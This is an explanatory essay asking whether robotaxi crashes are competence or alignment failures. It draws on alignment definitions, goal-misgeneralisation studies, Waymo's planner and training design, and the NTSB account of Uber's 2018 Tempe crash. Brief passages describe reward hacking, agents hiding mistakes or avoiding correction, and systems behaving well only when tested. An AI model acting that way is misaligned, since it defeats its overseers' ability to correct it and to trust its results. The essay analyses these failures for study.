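# Is robotaxi safety a problem of competence or of alignment?

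## What separates a competence failure from an alignment failure?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, within a defined area and set of conditions. Waymo, the autonomous driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 of them in 14 American cities in early November 2026, according to the company-research firm Sacra. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that the fleet was driving roughly 6 million driverless miles a week later that month, and a Waymo spokesperson said it was making over half a million trips a week. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana forecast a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026).

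These cars sometimes crash, break traffic law or block roads. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such failures have anything to do with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that their makers intend. The case for keeping the two subjects apart runs as follows:

1. Robotaxis fail because their software perceives, predicts or plans badly.
2. Alignment concerns systems whose goals diverge from the ones their developers or operators intended.
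3. A record of how well one system pursues the intended goal is weak evidence about whether another system will have the intended goal at all.
4. Waymo's record, however good or bad its crash figures, is therefore weak evidence about alignment.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that crash investigations and software logs can support or undermine. Premise 2 is a definition, and many researchers use a different one. Premise 3 usually goes unstated, and not everyone accepts it. In a 2022 exchange with Paul Christiano, for example, Stephen Casper expected tools that find hidden misalignment to be useful for self-driving cars too.

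### Trying to do what someone wants

The definition in premise 2 comes mostly from the alignment researcher Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is "trying to do" what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability.

Christiano models an aligned AI on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect or know too little about the employer's tastes. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. In his example, an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned. The AI has the right aim when that aim is described as "whatever my operator wants" (philosophers call this the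 *de dicto* reading), but it is wrong about which fruit the operator wants.

A robotaxi that fails to detect a cyclist differs from the assistant who bought apples, because the assistant understands that the employer has wishes and can ask about them. Christiano expects an aligned AI to work out when asking is worth the annoyance. In a common design, a robotaxi's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, scores candidate paths with a formula called the cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. Waymo's wishes affect that choice only so far as engineers have written or trained them into the software.

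Christiano warned that alignment becomes hard to talk about for systems of very low capability. If an assistant cannot recognise its operator or communicate with them, asking whether it is aligned may have no meaning. Rohin Shah, a researcher who later worked at Google DeepMind, made the same point about software that reads handwritten digits, which is useful without "trying" to help anybody. A robotaxi falls somewhere between the digit reader and the assistant. It picks actions by their predicted results, so one can sensibly ask which results it selects for. Selecting for certain results is having an aim in a weaker sense than Christiano had in mind, but any claim that a robotaxi is "aligned" or "misaligned" has to rest on that weaker sense.

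Shah also used the definition to divide up the work. Researchers had tended to split the problem into defining the right behaviour and then optimising for it. Shah proposed splitting it instead into motivation (building a system that tries to do what people want) and competence (making it able enough to succeed). He preferred this split mainly because a well-motivated but clumsy system would probably cause small problems, whereas a strong optimiser given a slightly wrong definition could cause very large ones. He conceded that the terms were informal and that little research had yet used them.

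Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thought the distinction useful but objected to the ranking that came with it. Helping people understand their own values, or defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems, takes a great deal of skill, so both jobs count as competence, and readers may therefore think them less urgent. Christiano accepted part of this objection, agreeing that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities and retracting a remark of his own that had done so. Likewise, calling a robotaxi crash a competence failure describes its cause but doesn't establish how serious it is.

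### When alignment means success

Dai also complained that others had used "alignment" more broadly and, in his view, earlier. Around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, the word could cover the whole task of building advanced AI that produces good outcomes. Christiano replied that this definition seems to include making an AI better at predicting the world, in which case alignment no longer differs from capability.

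Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at Berkeley, gave the two readings separate names in a 2020 overview of research areas. Intent alignment means getting a system to *try* to do what a person or institution wants, and impact alignment means getting it to *succeed*. Premise 2 is false if alignment means impact alignment. Waymo does not want its cars to hit things, so every crash its software causes is an alignment failure, regardless of what went wrong in the software.

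This broad reading is common in machine learning. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call one version of it Task Reliability, on which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. A robotaxi that brakes half a second late would be misaligned in this sense. They contrast this with Takeover Avoidance, a concept that grew out of worries about much more capable future systems, on which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Worries about takeover always concern misdirected competence, so making a system more capable can make them worse, whereas a car that overlooks cyclists needs more capability.

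Critch has also objected to the way his colleagues use the word "safety". On a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he recalled hearing many people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", and asked what AI safety is if AI-driven cars not crashing doesn't count. A blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, quotes his explanation that people worried about human extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism for it when the subject was hard to raise, and kept doing so afterward. Critch sees a real similarity between preventing crashes and preventing extinction, since both involve keeping a system within a set of acceptable states.

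His complaint does not refute the Waymo argument, however, because it is about safety and the argument is about alignment. Critch himself distinguishes the two. He also rates research on robustness to unfamiliar conditions at one out of ten for helpfulness against existential risk. Such research is much of what a robotaxi company needs, and he thinks it is unlikely ever to be neglected, because companies need it to sell anything.

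Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a good reason not to define alignment by outcomes. If harm is itself proof of misalignment, then misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that no test could refute. Harm can be accidental even when a system is aligned, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none. He proposes judging a system against intentions fixed in advance. This is easier for driving than for most uses of AI, since traffic law and many of the operator's requirements exist before the trip begins. Shashua, who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, raised a related worry with Shalev-Shwartz and Shammah in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020). They distinguish "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment and argue that a formal account that ignores the difference would condemn all technology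 as unsafe.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "misalignment" only for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that its outputs would do harm, they call the failure a mistake. They give the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. For mistakes, they recommend standard safety engineering, including tests, automatic checks on the safety of each action, and release in stages. The rest of the paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. This distinction is close to the Waymo argument in general form, but the comparison is complicated by their very broad definition of "knowing", which includes an "instinctive" bias that a model has picked up in training.

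Whether robotaxi safety is a problem of competence or of alignment is a factual question only if we define alignment by what a system is trying to do. On the impact reading, the definition already settles the answer.

### How a machine comes to have the wrong goal

Researchers describe two main routes to alignment failure. One is a misspecified objective, meaning a reward, cost or rule that produces behaviour its designers did not want even when the system follows it correctly. Designers can seldom measure what they care about directly, so they optimise something easier to measure. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, describe the usual result as an agent that looks highly proficient on the chosen metric but falls short by human standards.

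The other route, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the objective is correct. A system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

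They also give a formal criterion. Take the record τ of everything an agent does in the new environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that record if the system is pursuing some reward or other, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the system is a mere "device" that follows a fixed pattern without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the intended reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

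In plain terms, the behaviour fails at the intended task and yet looks more like the pursuit of something than like malfunction.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition that matters for cars. A failure counts as one of goal only if the system is still *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When paired with a partner that always chose the wrong order, it skilfully followed that one too, while its score kept falling. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, the same agent got stuck. Shah and colleagues classify the upside-down case as a failure of capability and the bad-partner case as a failure of goal. Neither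 classification requires the agent to have a "desire" or any internal representation of a goal, so we can apply the test to a car without knowing whether it has either.

### One stop sign, four causes

Suppose a robotaxi drives through a stop sign at walking pace and a driver on the crossing road has to brake. At least four different software faults could have caused this. A bystander couldn't tell which one did, but an engineer with the logs and a simulator often could.

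**(a) The car did not detect the sign.** The log of detected objects has no stop sign, perhaps because a branch hid the sign. The engineer replays the scene in simulation with the sign added by hand, and the car stops.

**(b) The car mispredicted the cross traffic.** The log contains the stop sign, the other vehicle, and a forecast that the other vehicle would turn off before the junction. If the engineer replaces the forecast with the vehicle's true path, the car waits. But a stop sign requires a stop even when nobody is coming, so a bad forecast can explain the near miss but not all of the violation. The engineer should also run the scene with an empty crossing road and a correct forecast. If the car still rolls through, it has been treating the stop sign as a give-way sign, and the fault is in its cost function.

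**(c) The cost function undervalued stopping.** Here detection and prediction are both correct, and the log shows the planner comparing a path that stops with one that does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost function gives stopping a penalty of 5 for delay and 1 for discomfort, for a total of 6, and gives rolling through a penalty of 3 for illegality and 1 for collision risk, for a total of 4. The planner takes the path with the lower total, as designed. If the engineer raises the penalty for illegality from 3 to 10 and changes nothing else, the total for rolling through becomes 11 and the car stops.

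**(d) The car learned to stop only where stopping had been checked.** A planner's training might cover many junctions but score stops only at those with a painted stop line. If the car then met a stop sign without a line, the engineer would look for evidence that the software registers the sign, a quick change in behaviour after a few extra training examples, and stopping that depends on the paint when the tester adds or removes it but leaves the sign in place. The last test uses the same design as the CoinRun experiment, with a stop line in place of the coin.

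| Cause | Alignment as trying | Alignment as succeeding | Misalignment as knowing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sign not detected | Competence failure | Alignment failure | Mistake |
| (b) Cross traffic mispredicted | Competence failure | Alignment failure | Mistake |
| (c) Stopping undervalued | Alignment failure, if the cost function counts as the car's aim | Alignment failure | Probably a mistake |
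| (d) Stops only where checked | Alignment failure, if the car could have stopped | Alignment failure | Depends on what the software represents |

Christiano's apples and oranges example suggests that (c) is an alignment failure, though some readers will call it a competence failure because the engineers chose a bad number and the car acted on it correctly. Christiano's shopper would buy oranges after learning the truth. A planner of this kind cannot learn that Waymo wants full stops, so it will keep rolling through until somebody rewrites the formula. Christiano does caution against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and few people make that their aim. This caution applies more to a network whose objective existed only during training than to a planner that recomputes its costs throughout the drive.

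We can check these verdicts by asking whether greater ability would remove the fault. Better detection would fix (a), and better forecasts would fix (b) to the extent that it is a forecasting problem. Neither would help with (c), and better forecasts might make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a planner combines a model of how the world will change with a systematically biased model of what is rewarding, improving the first model can make the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently. With perfect foresight, a car that undervalues stopping would have fewer near misses but might run more stop signs, because it could predict when nobody was coming.

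Cause (d) can turn out to be (c) on inspection. If the training process gave no score at junctions without a line, the feedback was correct but incomplete, and the result is goal misgeneralisation. If it rewarded quick progress there and did not penalise running the sign, the objective itself was wrong. Ji and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in language models that give harmful answers, where the classification depends on whether the people who scored the training examples had preferred such answers. Cause (d) does not require the car to distinguish a test from ordinary traffic and behave well only for the test. That would be a more alarming fault, and the clearest case of misalignment on Google DeepMind's definition.

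Premise 1 of the Waymo argument now seems less clear, because "plans badly" can describe a planner that searches poorly for a good path or one that searches well but uses the wrong cost function. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that many apparent blunders by AI systems in general come from subtly wrong goals taught in training. That may be true of some systems, but the claim needs evidence in each case, which can be hard to get. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that in real settings a wrong goal often leads to a capability failure as well, so the two are difficult to separate. If a car uses one large network to turn camera images directly into steering, there may be no list of detected objects to check, and an engineer trying to tell (a) from (d) has to fall back on moving signs and repainting lines.

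## How does a robotaxi choose its actions, and where could a wrong goal enter?

Waymo's software lies between the two designs above, the planner that scores paths with an explicit formula and the single network that turns camera images into steering. The company has described the main parts in blog posts and interviews, and its researchers have published studies of simplified versions. The posts are partly advertising, and they omit the formula that ranks paths in the cars now on the road.

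### From the sensors to the steering wheel

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a burning vehicle with an open lane beside it, an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) cover 360 degrees around the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, lidar measures the shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also uses a stored high-definition map, which leaves more computing power for whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

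Two models process these inputs. The faster one, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines the readings over time and produces a list of objects. It also produces embeddings, which are strings of numbers carrying information that no engineer has labelled. The slower one, the Driving VLM, is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is burning but the lane is clear, the encoder would detect an obstacle and a clear lane, and the VLM can add a signal that the fire is a reason to turn around. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow and too weak in spatial awareness to control the car themselves.

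A third component, the World Decoder, uses both sets of outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate candidate paths. In this case, the car might drive past, stop or turn around. The validation layer, a separate onboard system, checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The car's computer then sends commands to the steering and brakes. Waymo's other co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that none of this real-time work depends on the cloud.

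The cycle repeats many times a second. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research model tested in simulation. The software sampled 128 possible paths, picked one, drove the first tenth of a second of it, and then chose again.

The validation layer, which Waymo calls independent and a "hard backstop", is partly AI and uses some signals from the World Decoder. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the layer might miss them too. The layer checks for illegal or dangerous paths, so a safe and lawful path chosen for a bad reason would pass.

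### How Waymo trains the software

Waymo starts with one large foundation model and adapts it into three "teachers": a Driver, a Simulator that generates virtual traffic, and a Critic that evaluates driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo distils each one into a smaller "student" trained to reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

Imitating human drivers is the oldest part of the training. Baniodeh and colleagues trained a model on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. It learned much as a language model does, but it predicted the next small movement of eight road users instead of the next word. It saw five seconds of history and had to predict the following eleven. Waymo now has far more driverless mileage than manual mileage. When the Critic flags poor driving in the driverless logs,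 the company generates a better alternative and adds it to the training data. The Driver therefore learns partly from what people did and partly from what Waymo's own software rates as an improvement.

People seldom demonstrate how to escape a near-crash, so software that imitates them learns little about the most dangerous situations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tests reinforcement learning as a remedy. In this method, software tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it reports failure rates and reward formulas that Waymo's later posts don't include.

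The data came from more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier picked out the segments most likely to end in a collision or near miss. The reward had only two parts, with distances in metres:

R_collision = min(d_vehicle − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − d_edge, limited to values between −2 and 0

Here d_vehicle is the distance to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the road edge, counted as negative while the car is on the road. The car lost reward only by coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge, or by leaving the road. Lu and colleagues compared four methods, with these results when they trained on the hardest tenth of segments:

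| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The researchers counted any collision or departure from the road as a failure. On the hardest scenarios, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better form of imitation. Across all scenarios, however, that form of imitation failed slightly less often and covered more distance. The combined method's reward had not included progress. When the researchers added a small reward for it, the car covered significantly more distance without becoming much less safe, but a large one made performance worse.

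Waymo has since extended the approach. Peng, Luo and colleagues, in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, used reinforcement learning to make simulated road users more reliable. Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulation fell steadily as they used more computing power for training. Dolgov said in the podcast that passive observation and imitation are not enough, and that the Driver also needs reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. The Critic helps supply the reward. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a World Model that generates matching camera and lidar data for events its fleet may never have met, such as a tornado.

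### What a planner minimises

Planners differ, but in many of them the cost function is a weighted sum. For a candidate path x, its general form is:

J(x) = w₁·Collision(x) + w₂·Illegality(x) + w₃·Delay(x) + w₄·Discomfort(x) + w₅·Deviation(x)

- **Collision** is the estimated chance of hitting something, usually scaled by how bad the impact would be.
- **Illegality** counts breaches of traffic law, such as crossing a solid line.
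- **Delay** measures how little progress the path makes towards the destination.
- **Discomfort** grows with hard braking, sharp turns and sudden changes in acceleration.
- **Deviation** measures how far the path strays from the planned route or lane.

The weights w₁ to w₅ set how much delay the car will accept to avoid a given amount of risk. An absolute prohibition is a term with an infinite weight. A reward in reinforcement learning has the same form with the signs reversed, but it applies during training, before the car is on the road. GM's *Compound AI* describes a system with both kinds of control. It is trained with rewards and penalties for progress, collisions and boundary violations, and "guardrails" act directly on the paths while the car drives.

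Some of these terms may be present only implicitly. Baniodeh and colleagues had their research model choose the path y with the lowest value of

(average distance from y to the other sampled paths) − α × (progress of y − average progress).

This formula has no term for collisions or the law. They influence the choice only because the sampled paths resemble what careful human drivers did. α sets how strongly the car favours progress, and the researchers adjusted it by hand until all their models were about equally assertive compared with human drivers.

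### Where an unintended aim could enter

Human demonstrations contain bad habits. Many drivers roll through stop signs, for example, and a model that copies them will tend to do so too. Mobileye uses the term "alignment problem" for driving models' tendency to favour common but incorrect behaviour over correct behaviour that is rare. Mobileye sells a competing design, but its point applies to any system that learns by imitation. Restricting the data to trained safety drivers, as Baniodeh and colleagues did, should reduce the problem.

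A reward function can leave out something that matters or give it the wrong weight. Lu and colleagues gave no reward for obeying traffic law and relied on imitation to teach it. They sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the better imitation method by type. Seven of the combined method's failures, and none of the imitation method's, were collisions after the car entered another lane wrongly or merged badly. The samples are small, but the researchers attributed some failures to the missing reward. Changing the reward to improve one aspect of driving may also worsen another. In *DriveReward* (2026), adding a learned reward to a rule-based one made several driving models safer but slightly less efficient.

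Waymo looks for such faults. In a job advertisement, *2026 Summer Intern, PhD, Software Engineer, DUE*, the company seeks someone to identify "potential instances of reward hacking" in the driving agent and to improve its "alignment with intended driving behavior". Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The advertisement shows that Waymo considers this possible in training, but it doesn't show that a Waymo on the road has ever done it.

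The Critic applies its own standards for safety, legality, smoothness and comfortable braking. Waymo's *2026 Summer Intern, MS/PhD, Software Engineer, Learned Metrics* describes the company's automated system for assessing driving as "effectively Waymo's reward model". If such a model gave too little weight to leaving room for cyclists, reinforcement learning would teach the Driver to pass them closely, and the Critic, which also verifies fixes, would rate this as acceptable. Waymo argues that the Critic stops the Driver from "grading its own homework", but both are derived from the same foundation model and could share a blind spot. Expert human review before each release is a partial safeguard.

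If simulated road users give way more readily than real people, the Driver can learn to push in, because doing so earns rewards. The road users in the 2022 study could not react at all, because they replayed recorded movements. In 15 of the combined method's 40 sampled failures, one of them hit the car after the car had left its recorded path. Waymo now uses its World Model to test whether the Driver could safely have driven "more confidently" instead of yielding. The results are reliable only if the simulated drivers react as real ones would. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports a dispute over how realistic such simulations are. Waabi, a rival developer, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7% on its own test, and Waymo cites internal benchmarks.

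A wrong goal could enter even through hand-written rules, which seem safest because anyone can read them, since the people who write them still have to decide what the company wants. Dolgov told the podcast that a Waymo should avoid double parking when it drops off a passenger, but that a quick stop might sometimes be acceptable. Somebody has to define "quick". A limit of ten seconds and a limit of two minutes would produce noticeably different cars, and traffic law doesn't determine which one Waymo wants.

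### Does the car have a goal that could diverge?

A simple defence of the Waymo argument holds that a robotaxi has no goals, and so has nothing that could diverge from its makers' intentions. Dolgov's account of the software makes this hard to accept. In Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025), he discussed an equation from his doctoral thesis that also appears in Waymo's research, the state-action value function:

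Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Q is the expected total of future rewards R when a car in situation s takes action a and then follows its usual strategy. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ below 1. Dolgov paraphrased Q as "how good will the outcome be in the long run?" Software that learns to pick actions with a high Q selects for certain results, so the car has an aim in the weak sense described earlier. That aim can be wrong, because the results can differ from the ones the designers wanted.

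A better defence is that a robotaxi has little room to pursue a wrong aim, because it acts by steering, accelerating and braking. One model in the 2022 study chose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. A general-purpose AI agent can write and run programs, send messages and use other people's accounts, so it has far more ways to reach an unintended result, including ways to avoid correction.

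The car also plans only a short time ahead. Baniodeh and colleagues' model predicted eleven seconds ahead. In the 2022 study, the discount factor γ was 0.92, so a penalty 25 steps in the future counted for about an eighth of an immediate one. An agent that works on a task for hours may gain by hiding an early mistake, but a planner with an eleven-second horizon would gain little from doing so. Small errors can still add up, because a car that slightly undervalues stopping will do so at every junction, as will every other car running the same software.

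Finally, many of the results that matter in driving are easy to measure. Sensors can record a collision or a departure from the road, while judging an agent's legal research may take an expert. This advantage is limited because qualities such as smoothness have no single obvious measure, and Waymo built the Critic partly to assess them. Driving software increasingly learns these qualities the same way chatbots do. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the field's reinforcement learning methods to work on large language models, including training on human feedback. Waymo's cars also contain a descendant of Gemini, although it only advises the part of the system that drives.

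### The dispute over end-to-end models

Waymo argued in August 2026 that it is hard to understand the decisions of "pure" end-to-end models, which use a single network to go from raw sensor data to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that these models "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. The article gives no test results for either side.

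Waymo's researchers once fine-tuned a vision-language model, EMMA, to produce paths instead of text. Dolgov says it drove well in ordinary conditions but was orders of magnitude short of what driverless operation needs. He thinks a system that goes directly from pixels to paths takes a lot of computing to simulate, since every test requires a full set of artificial images. It also lacks the explicit objects, roads and speed limits that help engineers specify rewards and check paths.

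Developers on the other side, including Tesla, Waabi and the London company Wayve, reply that learned systems can handle situations nobody planned for. Wayve had raised $2.8 billion by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, bases the case partly on generated training data, which recombines real driving so that the car can reason through scenes it has never encountered. Nvidia answers the black-box complaint with Alpamayo, a model that explains its decisions in words. In the car, Nvidia runs Alpamayo beside a conventional driving system, and an arbitration layer chooses between their paths, according to Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026).

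The two camps therefore differ less than their slogans suggest. Dolgov himself calls Waymo's system end-to-end, because training signals pass through all of it, and says that Waymo adds structure on top. That structure includes a list of detected objects, which would help an engineer investigate why a car ran a stop sign. The engineer would still need to rerun the scene with the sign added or removed, because the World Decoder also receives the unlabelled embeddings. A sign missing from the list could therefore have influenced the path, and a listed sign could have had no effect.

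## What did investigators find had gone wrong in the best-documented crashes?

Companies seldom publish the logs of their driverless cars, but two crashes led to second-by-second accounts of what the software detected and how it responded. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Less is public about Waymo's collisions with a towed truck, with gates and chains, and with a child near a school.

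Two federal agencies investigate robotaxi crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents but cannot order recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the fix is usually a software update.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

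Uber's car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a safety driver behind the wheel, so strictly speaking it was not a robotaxi. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, it was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. That was much further than the car needed to stop. The software then had to predict where she would go, which it did in two steps. It gave each object a label (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other"), and it predicted a path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out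 the results:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
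| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate Herzberg's speed and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like other vehicles or bicycles in it. Neither prediction had her crossing the road. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

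The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and even the right label might have helped only if it had lasted. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by tracking the person's speed while its label for that person stayed the same. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the drivers' training covered such crossings.

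At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for either of two things:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity
- braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over, although the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the crash after that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.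 In this crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's limits on braking were a problem as well as the one-second delay. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because its braking would not have reached full strength in time. Uber later raised its limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

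The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

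The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked its video recordings of the drivers.

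After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the crash data through the new software, the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, although it comes from Uber. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not show how much each change contributed.

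### A failure to recognise or a failure to decide?

People who debate AI risk have disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Some see it as a failure to recognise an object. They argue that a driverless car has clear goals and that Uber's car needed only to notice something solid moving into its lane, which is very different from the problem of giving an AI system the right values.

The opposing view is that the software failed to decide what to do about an object it had not recognised. Recognising Herzberg would have prevented the crash, but streets will always contain things that no classifier can name. A car that braked for all of them would be slow and frustrating to ride in. Designers therefore need a better rule for handling unrecognised objects, and forecasts that still work when a label changes or is wrong.

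The log supports the second view. The car's lidar detected a solid object for about five seconds, but Uber's software discarded the object's positions and treated unidentified objects as stationary. If it had kept the positions, it could have calculated that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane, even without identifying it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes the crash to "a cascade of poor design decisions".

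A bad decision about an unknown object is still different from a wrong goal. The log contains no evidence that the planner accepted a collision with a pedestrian to keep moving. For most of the five seconds, it was choosing a path on the false assumption that nothing would be in the way. Even those who saw the crash as a failure to decide thought that driving required a more limited kind of AI safety, systems that stay reliable in unusual situations, rather than a full solution to alignment.

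The one-second delay fits the competence reading less well, because the software had already correctly predicted a collision. Hackaday explains the delay as a trade-off, since a car that brakes at every possible hazard annoys its passengers and may be hit from behind, while one that waits for certainty will sometimes brake too late. Uber accepted more late braking in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to step in when the car didn't brake in time. The NTSB thought such a delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but that it reduced safety when combined with a design that didn't brake if braking could only make a crash less severe.

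This resembles the stop-sign example in which the planner undervalues stopping, because the car followed a rule that gave too little weight to a serious harm. But Uber's engineers had chosen the delay deliberately, and the car did what they had designed it to do. If alignment means trying to do what the developer wants, the car was not misaligned, and the delay was a bad decision by the developer.

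### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

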